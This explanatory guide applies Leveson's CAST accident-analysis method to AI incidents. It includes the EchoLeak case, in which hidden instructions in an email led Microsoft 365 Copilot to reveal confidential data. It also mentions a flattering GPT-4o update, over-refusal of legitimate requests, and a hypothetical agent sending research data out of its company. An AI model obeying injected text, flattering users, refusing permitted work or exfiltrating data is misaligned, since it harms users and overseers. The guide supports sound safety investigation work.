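# Using CAST, a systems-theoretic accident analysis method, to investigate AI incidents

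## What CAST is and the ideas behind it

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for working out why an accident happened. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for aircraft, chemical plants and other systems in which machines, people and organisations share control. The analyst attributes an accident to shortcomings in the whole system of controls, from valves and software up to the regulator, and tries to explain why those controls did not prevent the loss.

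CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general theory of how accidents happen that Leveson set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she built working procedures on that theory, including CAST. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) arranges the CAST procedure in five steps instead of the book's nine.

### The trouble with chains of events

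Most accident reports describe a chain of events, each causing the next. For example, moisture corrodes and weakens the metal of a steel pressure tank until the tank bursts under its working pressure and fragments hit somebody. An engineer who sees the accident this way looks for a link to break, such as by coating the steel, thickening the wall, putting up a mesh screen, or lowering the pressure as the tank ages. Leveson grants that this works well for physical breakdowns in simple systems. But the chain leaves out the money worries that lead a plant to keep its ageing tank at full pressure.

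A chain of events also has no natural beginning. An investigator who works backwards from a loss has to stop at some event and call it the "root cause", even though there is always an earlier one. Investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of event, the first event they know how to fix, the end of the records, or an event they can blame without embarrassing anyone important. They often stop at a person because, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed, it is hard to trace causes back through a human being.

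Investigators also choose how to link the events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted the radio beacon Rozo typed "R" into the flight management computer. In the computer, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but the link between them could be the pilot's haste, the missing cross-check by the other pilot, a chart and a database that used different codes, a display that gave no warning, the airline's training, the chart company's failure to tell airlines about the mismatch, or the lack of an international standard for such databases. Leveson lists all seven and points out that any one of them is enough to link the events.

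The choice can lead to deaths. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and it took an exceptional pilot to land the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974, the same thing happened to a fully loaded DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

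Event chains also tend to start too late. In December 1984, a worker at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, washed out pipes that nobody had sealed off with a safety disk. Water reached a tank of methyl isocyanate, and the escaping gas killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed the worker. But managers had earlier switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and raised its high-temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees Celsius to allow for the warmer tank. They had also stopped the logging of temperatures and halved the maintenance and operating staff. Leveson argues that with the plant in that state, some other slip would have set off a release if this one had not.

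These cases show that event chains can mislead, but Leveson picked them to make a point, so they don't show how often this happens. In April 2026, Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientific comparisons of the newer tools with the traditional ones were still only beginning.

### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, a system is safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits. A household thermostat, for example, is a *controller*, and the process it controls is the temperature of a room. Each command to switch the heater on or off is a *control action*, and the temperature readings sent back by a sensor are *feedback*. The thermostat uses these readings to store a value for the room's current temperature, alongside the temperature the householder has set. This internal picture is its *process model*. Its *control algorithm* is the rule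 for turning that picture into a command, which is to switch the heater on when the room is below the set temperature and off when it reaches it.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe the process's state, and a model of the process. The model deserves the most attention when investigating an accident, because the controller uses it to choose its actions and it can be wrong. For example, if a builder mounts a thermostat's sensor above a radiator, the thermostat's process model will put the room at 21 degrees while the far side is at 15. The far side stays cold even though the sensor is accurate, the control rule is sensible, and the heater works.

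People can also be controllers in this loop. A pilot's process model is called a mental model. Anyone who supervises an automated controller needs two mental models, one of the process and one of how the automation behaves. At Cali, the pilots' model of the automation was wrong because they did not understand how the computer labelled beacons.

When a controller's picture of the process no longer matches the real process, unsafe control actions follow. They take four forms: the controller gives a command that creates danger, doesn't give one that the situation requires, gives one too early or too late, or stops one too soon or continues it too long. A sound command can also fail to be carried out, as when a valve sticks or an employee ignores an instruction.

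### How an accident happens when every part works

Leveson's clearest example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into the condenser that removed the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were, as its specification required. Catalyst had happened to go in just before, and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

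In engineering, a part fails when it does not do what its specification requires. Nothing failed here by that definition, and more reliable parts would have produced the same release. The design lacked a rule linking the two valves: water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. This is why Leveson separates safety from reliability. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but they can't judge its safety without considering the rest of the plant.

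Leveson found something similar in her published CAST analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. The protective devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. One shut automatically to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas that was building up pressure. Operators and designers believed that the catalyst could not react with the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

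### Losses, hazards and the control structure

An analyst has to say which limits matter before asking who should have enforced them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a *loss* as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The distinction is useful in practice because the engineers of a nuclear power station, for example, cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can do something about a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

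A *safety constraint* is a hazard restated as a rule. If the hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep at least that separation. A further constraint is that if they do get too close, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision.

The people and systems that enforce constraints must themselves be monitored, which creates a hierarchy of control loops called the *control structure*. In a typical regulated industry, it runs from the legislature through regulators, company management and operations managers to the operators, the automated controllers and the physical process. Laws, standards, budgets and instructions pass down the hierarchy, while inspection results, incident reports and complaints pass up it. Leveson draws two such hierarchies side by side, one for the organisations that develop a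 system and one for those that run it, because each group depends on what the other knows.

Everyone in the structure works from a process model, including people far from the machinery. A refinery manager needs a model of how well staff maintain the safety equipment, and developers need a model of their own testing. The United States lost a Milstar satellite after someone mistyped a value in the data for the launcher's flight computer. None of the groups of developers was testing the software with the real data, and each thought another group was.

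In STAMP, an accident occurs because the control structure did not enforce the safety constraints. Analysts still have to judge what to include in that structure. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and an analyst can always add a higher level of control. This resembles the problem of deciding where to stop in an event chain. Leveson starts at the physical process and adds a controller only when it helps explain an inadequacy already found at a lower level. This rule limits the analyst's discretion, although two careful analysts could still draw different structures.

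### CAST, STPA and the five steps

The two main methods based on STAMP are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and CAST. STPA is for finding hazards before an accident happens. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out scenarios that would produce them. CAST starts from a loss or near miss that has already happened. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) distinguishes finding the inadequate control that caused an accident, which is the purpose of CAST, from finding inadequate control in a design, which is the purpose of STPA. Because both methods use the same diagram, a CAST team can start from the control structure in an earlier STPA. If the physical evidence is gone, the team can also use STPA to generate scenarios to consider. The main alternatives to CAST for analysing accidents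 are AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS.

The five steps of a CAST analysis are these:

1. Assemble the basic information: the boundary of the system, the loss, the hazard, the safety constraints, and the events, set down without blame.
2. Model the control structure that was supposed to keep the system out of that hazard.
3. Analyse each component of the structure, asking what it contributed to the loss and why its controller acted in that way.
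4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole, the *systemic factors* that weaken many controllers at once, such as poor coordination or a weak safety culture.
5. Create an improvement programme, with recommendations, people responsible for them, and checks on whether the changes work.

The order is loose, and analysts often return to an earlier step when a later one turns up a new controller.

In one published example of CAST, Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, analyzed the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* sets out his analysis level by level. The aircraft took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it, although nothing on board had failed. The crew were on runway 26 but believed they were on runway 22. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and their chart did not match the taxi route, which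 construction had altered. The only air traffic controller on duty, who was also tired and was doing two jobs, cleared them for take-off without confirming where they were.

The fourth step shows a pattern that isn't visible at any single level. The airport authority and the federal office overseeing the construction both relied on official notices to inform pilots of the changes. The airline relied on the airport's information broadcast to pass local notices on to its crews, but the broadcast did not include all of them.

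### Hindsight, and the question "who"

Hindsight bias is the habit of judging a past decision by what people learned afterwards. The phrases "should have" and "could have" are signs of it in an accident report. Leveson analyzes a real report on a chemical tank overflow that injured several workers. A control-room operator tried to fill the tank, saw no flow on the meter, and closed the valve. Twelve minutes later a high-level alarm sounded. The operator acknowledged it and turned to an urgent alarm elsewhere in the plant, and within minutes the tank overflowed. The investigators wrote that the available evidence "should have been sufficient" to show that the tank was filling.

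Leveson's remedy is to write out the operator's process model at the moment of the decision. The control panel showed the valve as closed, because it displayed the command and not the valve's actual position. The flow meter showed no flow, and a colleague who had gone to look had seen none. A lower alarm, at 7.5 feet, had not sounded, and the operator did not know that it was broken. The alarm that did sound gave a false warning about once a month and had never signalled a serious problem. Nearly everything the operator could observe suggested that the tank was not filling. The investigators objected that the operator could have called up trend data. Leveson answers by citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who distinguishes data that exist somewhere in a system from data that a busy person has reason to look at.

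The two explanations lead to different recommendations. The investigators recommended reinforcing the operators' duty to respond to alarms. Leveson would rather give operators accurate readings of the valve's position and the liquid's level, and find out why safety-related work orders at the plant took three months on average. Asking who erred tends to lead to a reprimand and leave the misleading panel in place. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, describes the same tendency in health care, where in-depth incident analyses often concentrate on front-line error and blame.

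CAST analysts ask how each controller's behaviour contributed to the loss and why it made sense at the time. They assume that most people mean well. If somebody was incompetent, they ask why the organisation hired that person and kept them in the job. They keep investigating even if someone acted maliciously. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that the water at Bhopal got in through sabotage, and Leveson replied that this would matter for legal liability but not for understanding why the accident occurred. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes leave blame to the courts, so a CAST analysis cannot replace a finding of responsibility.

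### What counts as an AI incident

In STAMP's terms, an AI incident is a loss or near miss in which an AI system acted as a controller or supplied information on which another controller acted. This definition includes systems that only advise. Leveson argued in 2004, about software in general, that a decision aid indirectly controls the process and that its errors can lead to accidents, so the aid is still part of the control loop when a human signs off on the final decision. The harm need not be physical, since income wrongly taken is also a loss. The AI system need not have malfunctioned either, just as the reactor's computer did not.

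The definition covers both automated systems that follow written rules and *learned controllers*, whose behaviour comes from training on data, although a neural network may not have a process model in the sense that a thermostat does. In her 2026 paper, Leveson remarks on the subject only once, saying that bringing AI into process control will make work harder for operators who already struggle to supervise automation. Few CAST analyses of AI incidents have been published so far.

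## Stating the loss, the hazard and the events

In the first step of a CAST analysis, investigators write a short record of the basic information. They need to word it carefully, because naming a cause or a culprit in it would prejudge the investigation.

### Choosing an incident and setting the boundary

There are too many AI incidents to analyse each one in depth. The AI Incident Database, a public archive drawn from news reports, added fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Globaia cites. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog post based on Leveson's handbook, argues for analysing fewer accidents in more depth. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that regulators have called on operators to set clear priorities among incidents, including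 near misses.

A near miss is an event that caused no loss but could have under other conditions. Because CAST covers near misses, it makes sense to judge an incident's severity by what could have happened. An incident is also a better candidate for CAST analysis if several controllers had a chance to prevent it, and if the records still exist.

EchoLeak meets the first two conditions. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's inbox, reveal confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to illustrate its own framework, not CAST, so the CAST statements about EchoLeak below are a reconstruction from that paper's account.

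Investigators next decide what to include in the system. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to include the parts over which the designers have some control. For EchoLeak, those are the language model, the software around it, the assistant's permissions, and the people at Microsoft and at the customer who set those permissions. The attacker is outside the system because neither company can control what strangers write in emails. A malicious email is therefore treated as a condition of the environment, as wind is for a nuclear plant.

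A narrower boundary around the model alone would leave out the permissions and the filters. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) criticizes AI risk analysis for examining the training data or the model in isolation, which overlooks hazards that arise when components interact. The boundary also limits what an investigation can recommend. If the customer investigates alone and treats Copilot as a fixed product, it can recommend changes to permissions but not to the product's design.

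### Writing the loss, the hazard and the constraint

Leveson and Thomas suggest writing the losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and restating each value as a loss. The loss statement should not mention a component or a cause. For EchoLeak, "loss of sensitive information" is enough.

A hazard statement has three parts: the system, the condition to prevent, and a reference to the losses that could follow. An example of the system and condition is "The office system releases confidential information to people who have no right to it." Two safety constraints follow from this hazard. The system must not release confidential information to those people, and somebody or something must detect any release and limit the damage. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as an email filter, because choosing one this early can lead investigators to overlook better ones.

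"The model was biased" is a poor hazard statement. It names one component and offers a cause, and "biased" is as vague as "unsafe", which Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use in hazards. It also directs the investigation to the training data before anyone has asked how people used the model's output. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), which applies CAST to a medical algorithm, instead states that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in a care programme. This describes what went wrong for patients and leaves the reason open. But the programme had a limited number of places, so even a fair system could have broken the matching constraint that high-risk patients must be enrolled. A more exact hazard would be that patients with equal medical need have unequal access to the programme.

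The table applies the same rules to four kinds of AI system. Its statements are illustrations and do not come from published CAST analyses.

| System | Loss | Statement to avoid | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Death or injury | The camera missed the pedestrian | The car is closer to a person than the minimum safe distance | The car must keep at least that distance from people |
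| Care programme | Death or illness | The model was biased | Patients with equal need have unequal access | Patients with equal need must have equal access |
| Benefits agency | Income wrongly taken | The algorithm miscalculated the debt | The agency is collecting money from people who do not owe it | The agency must collect money only from people who owe it |
| Office assistant | Loss of sensitive information | The model fell for a trick | The system releases confidential information to people with no right to it | The system must not release confidential information to them |

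Analysts often find it hard to choose the right level of detail. In *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) report teaching the method to staff of the US nuclear regulator. Some of the staff struggled to keep "things at the appropriate level", a problem the paper associates with detail-minded experts. As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if a system has more than seven to ten.

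### Losses and hazards in 100 AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also identified losses and hazards across 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, using the concepts of CAST's first step but not carrying out full CAST analyses. They relied on earlier labelling by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had classified more than 200 of the database's entries, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Walsh and Schulker focused on incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and somebody suffered, or nearly suffered, injury, loss or damage.

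The analysis identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Death or injury and property damage were the most common losses, followed by loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits. The physical losses came mostly from AI systems that move, such as vehicles, although medical decision aids also led to some. A common cause was failing to keep a minimum separation. Loss of freedom or income came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the common hazards were imposing a sanction and withholding a benefit.

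Walsh and Schulker concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the remedies might be. An investigator can therefore borrow hazard statements from older fields such as aviation, where the separation hazard is familiar. The conclusion is not very surprising, because Leveson and Thomas define hazards without reference to their causes, so a hazard that mentioned AI would usually break their rules. The selection criteria also favoured familiar harms by requiring a tangible injury, loss or damage.

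The counts can't show how often AI systems cause harm. The database holds only incidents that reporters noticed and published, and nobody knows how many harms went unnoticed or how often AI was used safely. The rise to 362 incidents in 2025 could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more press attention, or all of these.

News reports also obscure differences between causes. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two crashes involving the same automated vehicle. In one it reacted badly to unexpected braking, and in the other it misread a stop sign, but a coarse classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. In another entry, a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities, and classifiers attributed this to "distributional bias". Press coverage did not show whether, for example, the developers' instructions to human raters had shaped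 the chatbot's behaviour.

### When stakeholders disagree about the loss

Any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable can count as a loss, but Leveson and Thomas write that management, regulators or customers may define the losses to consider. The people an AI system harms often belong to none of these groups. For example, a welfare claimant is not the customer who bought the agency's software.

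Suppose the agency uses that software to stop payments to people it flags as ineligible. The agency counts improper payments as a loss, and a claimant whose payment it stops by mistake counts being unable to pay rent as one. Both losses belong in the analysis, each with its own hazard. The constraints for preventing these hazards conflict, because a stricter check that stops more improper payments will usually also cut off more people who are entitled to payment. Recording both constraints lets the investigator ask later who decided the trade-off and what they knew about its effects.

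AI assistants pose a similar problem. Ezell and colleagues note that when developers reward an assistant for refusing malicious requests, it may start refusing legitimate ones too. An investigator who lists only the harm from dangerous answers as a loss will count every refusal as a success, including refusals of legitimate requests.

CAST has no procedure for settling such disagreements. Stakeholders can rank the losses, but a ranking is also a value judgement. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to document any loss they exclude. Recording who proposed the loss and who decided to exclude it would also help readers see whether the people affected had a say.

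### Listing the events and turning them into questions

The event list covers the proximal events, those close to the loss. In *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, an online summary of Leveson's handbook, Joel Parker Henderson tells analysts to describe what happened without conclusions or blame, and to write down questions to answer in later steps. In practice, each entry should record who or what did something, and when. Words such as "failed", "ignored" and "because" usually mean that the entry includes an explanation. For example, an analyst who writes "The filter failed to catch the email" is assuming that the filter's designers meant it to catch such emails. "The email reached the model" records the event without that assumption.

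For EchoLeak, the list and its first questions could look like this:

1. An outsider sends an email containing hidden instructions. Whose emails could Copilot read, and who decided that?
2. The text of the email enters the material on which Copilot is working. What checks did the text pass through, and what were they designed to find?
3. Copilot reveals confidential information. How did the model tell a user's request from text in an email, and what stood between its output and the outside world?
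4. The researchers report the flaw, and Microsoft changes the product. What had Microsoft tested before release, and how did it check the fix?

The questions are about how the controls worked and why people set them up as they did. An investigator who asked "Why didn't Microsoft test for this?" would be assuming that it didn't and that it should have. Louise Roe, writing for England's maternity safety investigators, compiled interview questions that invite staff to tell, explain or describe. She reworded any that sounded like accusations.

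CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, found that strict no-blame interviewing can bias an inquiry. Interviewers avoid asking what workers did and focus on things that are safer to criticise, such as procedures, production pressure or the organisation. Someone investigating an AI incident should still ask the engineer who approved a release what they checked and what they expected to happen.

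The threat of punishment damages the evidence more. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Crew members aboard a radar aircraft gave conflicting accounts of who was responsible for tracking unidentified aircraft. Leveson concluded that the testimony alone could not show exactly what had gone wrong, because the witnesses faced a possible court-martial. A question can also be worth keeping when its answer does not help explain the loss. Leveson used the inquiry to examine weaknesses that may have played no part in the shootdown, such as the loosely defined role of the instructors on board.

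### The evidence an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and email accounts:

- **Activity logs** record the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. They include prompts, web pages or emails that the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. The written reasoning may not match the process that actually produced an action.
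- **System documentation and access** cover the exact version, its settings, a history of changes and, for serious incidents, access to the model so that investigators can re-run the events.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent obtained access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after.

The history of changes to a model can point to possible causes that an investigator could not find from conversations alone. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem.

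According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators of EchoLeak would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and documentation of its defences before and after the fix. Public accounts leave out most of this evidence, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway.

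Logs may also disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. Logs contain private information, so keeping everything forever would also cause harm. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They would put redacted logs in the incident report and reserve fuller ones for investigators.

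Their list centres on the agent. A CAST team also has to explain the behaviour of the people and organisations above the agent, so it needs release approvals, staffing plans, complaints, meeting minutes and correspondence with regulators.

A log is of little use if someone can alter it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages, cites the earlier messages on which it acted, and states the effect it intends. The system seals these messages so that any later change is detectable. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned log, they framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect on findings drawn from the signed record.

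In Audita, the operator starts an audit by declaring an adverse outcome as a testable condition, such as a robot coming closer to a person than the permitted distance. This is very close to a hazard in CAST, and a hazard stated precisely enough could serve as the trigger. Unlike CAST, Audita then grades responsibility. Its software searches for a smallest set of messages that would have averted the outcome had they been different, if necessary while holding certain other messages fixed. If the set contains X messages and W others are held fixed, the author of each message in the set scores 1/(X + W). For example, if two commands were each enough to cause an injury, both would have had to change, so each command's author scores one half.

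In Audita, blame also requires that a participant broke a registered duty. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In a CAST analysis, an investigator can also question the duties, because a participant can follow a bad rule perfectly. The investigator could therefore use Audita's signed records without accepting its verdicts.

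Du and Chen tested the system only in simulations and on language models solving mathematics problems. The system does not cover harms that build up gradually without a moment when a condition becomes true, such as a slow loss of access to medical care. It also misses any influence outside the recorded channel, such as a manager's remark about a deadline, so investigators would still have to interview people.

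## Drawing the control structure around an AI system

In the second step, investigators draw the controllers that were supposed to prevent the hazard, as they existed at the time of the loss. They use the diagram to decide whom to interview and which decisions to examine, so any controller they leave out will probably be missing from their findings.

### Building the diagram from the bottom

Height in the diagram represents authority, so control actions point down and feedback points up. Other information, such as messages between colleagues of equal rank, runs sideways. Leveson and Thomas stress that the arrows show functions rather than physical connections. A pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a radio and a satellite, but the diagram needs only one arrow, labelled with the command.

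The analyst starts with the controlled process and asks who or what could have enforced the safety constraint on it. The analyst then assigns each of these controllers a responsibility and works out which control actions, process model and feedback it needs. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. It therefore needs a command that pulses the brakes, and its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. Wheel-speed readings can supply that information, so the analyst draws them as feedback.

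The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The controlled process is the movement of information out of the customer's office system. The table below is reconstructed from public accounts, not taken from a published CAST analysis, and the responsibilities it lists are inferred.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
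| Copilot | Answer requests without releasing confidential information to outsiders | Retrieve emails and files, write answers | The origin of each piece of text, and who can see the answer |
| User | Decide what to ask for and check the result | Requests | A record of what Copilot read and did |
| Customer's administrators | Limit what Copilot can reach | Permission settings | Access records and alerts |
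| Microsoft's product team | Design and test the defences | Releases, filters, updates | Test results and outside researchers' reports |

An investigator would also check whether the user received any sign of the attack.

A control structure is easiest to draw by starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* starts with a diagram that puts the chemical plant and the emergency services side by side, under the Dutch authorities and the European Union. A second diagram divides the plant into operators, the process control system, operations managers, safety managers and executives. MIT OpenCourseWare's CAST assignment has students include every controller's responsibilities. Analysts can keep these in a table if they don't fit in the boxes.

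### Why a data flow is not a control action

Software engineers usually draw diagrams of where data goes, but a CAST analyst can't simply copy one, because an arrow that shows data moving may not represent any authority. Leveson and Thomas use "control" to mean making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with authority over the level below and some supervision of it. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the declaration is feedback because pilots can't give them orders.

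The EchoLeak email is harder to place, because its sender had a goal and could change what Copilot did. But the sender had no authority over Copilot, so the diagram should show the email as an external input. Drawing it this way leads the investigator to ask how an input came to act as a command.

A control arrow represents a control action, whether or not anyone obeyed it. If a hospital tells doctors to check every computer-generated alert, the diagram should include that instruction even if the doctors ignore it. The investigator can later ask why they ignored it.

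Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing control with feedback rarely changes the results of an STPA. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will still consider, at a later stage, what happens if it is late or missing. The confusion can matter more in an AI incident investigation, because it can make it seem that a person was free to overrule a model when they were not.

### Controller, sensor or adviser

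An AI model can occupy several positions in a control structure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four. People may control the AI directly, or control a larger process that contains it. They may also control a process through an automated controller that contains AI, or use AI to help them make their own control decisions. Leveson notes that software may now do the work of sensors, so a model can also act as a sensor. For example, a vision model can report the positions of pedestrians to a car's planning software.

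An AI system's position in the control structure depends on how people use it, and can change while the software stays the same. Rismani and colleagues studied a Dutch system, then in development, for predicting sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. If doctors may choose whether to act on an alert, the alert is feedback and the system is advisory. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is a control action and the system moves above the doctors in the diagram.

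The AI had a different role in each of the study's two other cases. In a Canadian project to automate insulin injections, a learning algorithm and a pump set the dose without human approval, so both were controllers. In a tool that generates images for storyboards, the image model was a controlled process, and artists controlled it through their prompts.

An analyst can work out a model's position in the control structure by finding out what happened when someone disagreed with it. If a doctor could dismiss an alert with one click and no consequences, the system was an adviser. It was closer to a controller if the doctor had to justify the dismissal in writing to a manager during a busy shift, regardless of how the system was described in its manual. If the rules changed before the incident, the analyst should draw a separate structure for each period.

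### Developers, deployers and users

Often one organisation, the developer, builds an AI system and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The developer trains and updates the model, the deployer decides what it may do and whether staff must follow its output, and the user works with it day to day. One organisation can fill all three roles, but each role still needs its own box in the diagram because it involves different decisions and feedback.

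Development and operation also need separate parts of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues divided each of their three systems into three parts and drew a diagram of each part, nine in all. The parts depended on where people or machines made decisions, but they generally covered data, development and use. The developers had little insight into what their models had learned, so a boundary around the model alone would have contained little that anyone could control. A later section covers how to draw data and training in detail.

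The links between the parts matter as much as the parts. In the storyboard case, developers trained models on datasets that other teams had put together earlier, and the two groups gave each other no feedback. A responsible-AI analyst gave safety requirements to a product manager, who passed them on to the data scientists. The analyst got no feedback from the data scientists, so couldn't tell whether the data met the requirements.

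Leveson's Moerdijk diagram includes the outside supplier of the catalyst that nobody had retested. A deployer is in a similar position to the plant's when a developer updates a model that the deployer has already approved. The investigator should therefore draw an arrow from the developer to the deployer for update notices, and find out whether anyone at the deployer was responsible for testing the updates.

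### How high to go

Leveson's rule is that a higher controller belongs in the diagram only if it helps explain a problem below it. In an AI incident, the usual reasons to add one are a deadline, a budget or a missing rule. If engineers skipped a test because executives had fixed the launch date, the executives belong in the diagram. If no law required the test, the regulator may belong there too, and so may the legislature if the regulator had no power to require it.

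A control structure that stops at too low a level can leave an explanation incomplete. Barrett and colleagues leave management and regulators out of their detailed analysis, but one of their scenarios begins with regulators who give a company no clear safety constraints, perhaps because AI is developing faster than regulation. An investigator who found this in a real case would have to add the regulators to the control structure to explain it.

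### Control on paper and control in practice

Policies and organisation charts describe the controls that an organisation meant to have. CAST analysts need to know which controls were operating at the time of the loss, and these can be very different. At Moerdijk, Shell had procedures for assessing the risks of changes to the plant, but staff did not follow them or use them effectively. Managers assigned the start-up to operators who lacked the qualifications set out in the plant's own safety report. Leveson adds that Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the right procedures existed on paper, with only a few spot checks of whether staff used them, so the inspectors' feedback was mostly about documents.

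Investigators can draw the control structure from documents first, then correct it using interviews and logs, marking each difference. Leveson's three management terms help with the comparison. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions available to it, and accountability depends partly on feedback. For example, a safety reviewer at an AI company may be responsible for stopping a dangerous release but have no authority to delay one. The documents may show this review as a control, but the reviewer can only give advice.

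Investigators without inside access have to infer some of the control structure. For her Moerdijk analysis, Leveson relied on the official accident report, Shell's public website and her general knowledge of the industry. She writes that her diagram "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell", but argues that this has little effect on the analysis because somebody ought to have held each responsibility. That argument is reasonable for chemical plants, which have had decades to settle who does what, but weaker for AI companies, where people still disagree about whether the developer or the deployer should test for a given danger. An outsider who guesses which of them had that duty may address a recommendation to the wrong organisation.

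### Structures drawn before an incident

Researchers have drawn more control structures for AI systems before an incident, using STPA, than after one, using CAST. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical company that develops frontier AI (the most capable models). The company lets a language-model agent write code and run experiments on confidential research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The loss is the theft of intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

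Mylius draws one diagram of the company and another of the agent's immediate surroundings, where other models and a human auditor check its work. The scenario comes from an earlier outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius works out how four example unsafe control actions could happen. In one, the safeguards team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent, and security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders. In another, the software sends a command to reset the agent's memory, but nothing confirms that the reset worked. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these problems, and the earlier outline was not meant to be exhaustive.

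Mylius also argues that a company with such diagrams could start a CAST investigation quickly after a serious incident. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real AI deployment. Investigators would still have to check the planned structure against what people actually did, and they might have to extend it. For example, the research leaders who resist the shutdown are not among the 14 entities Mylius lists, so a CAST team would need to add them to explain the delay. All six losses in the analysis are the company's own, although Mylius notes that a full analysis could include others, such as harm to national security.

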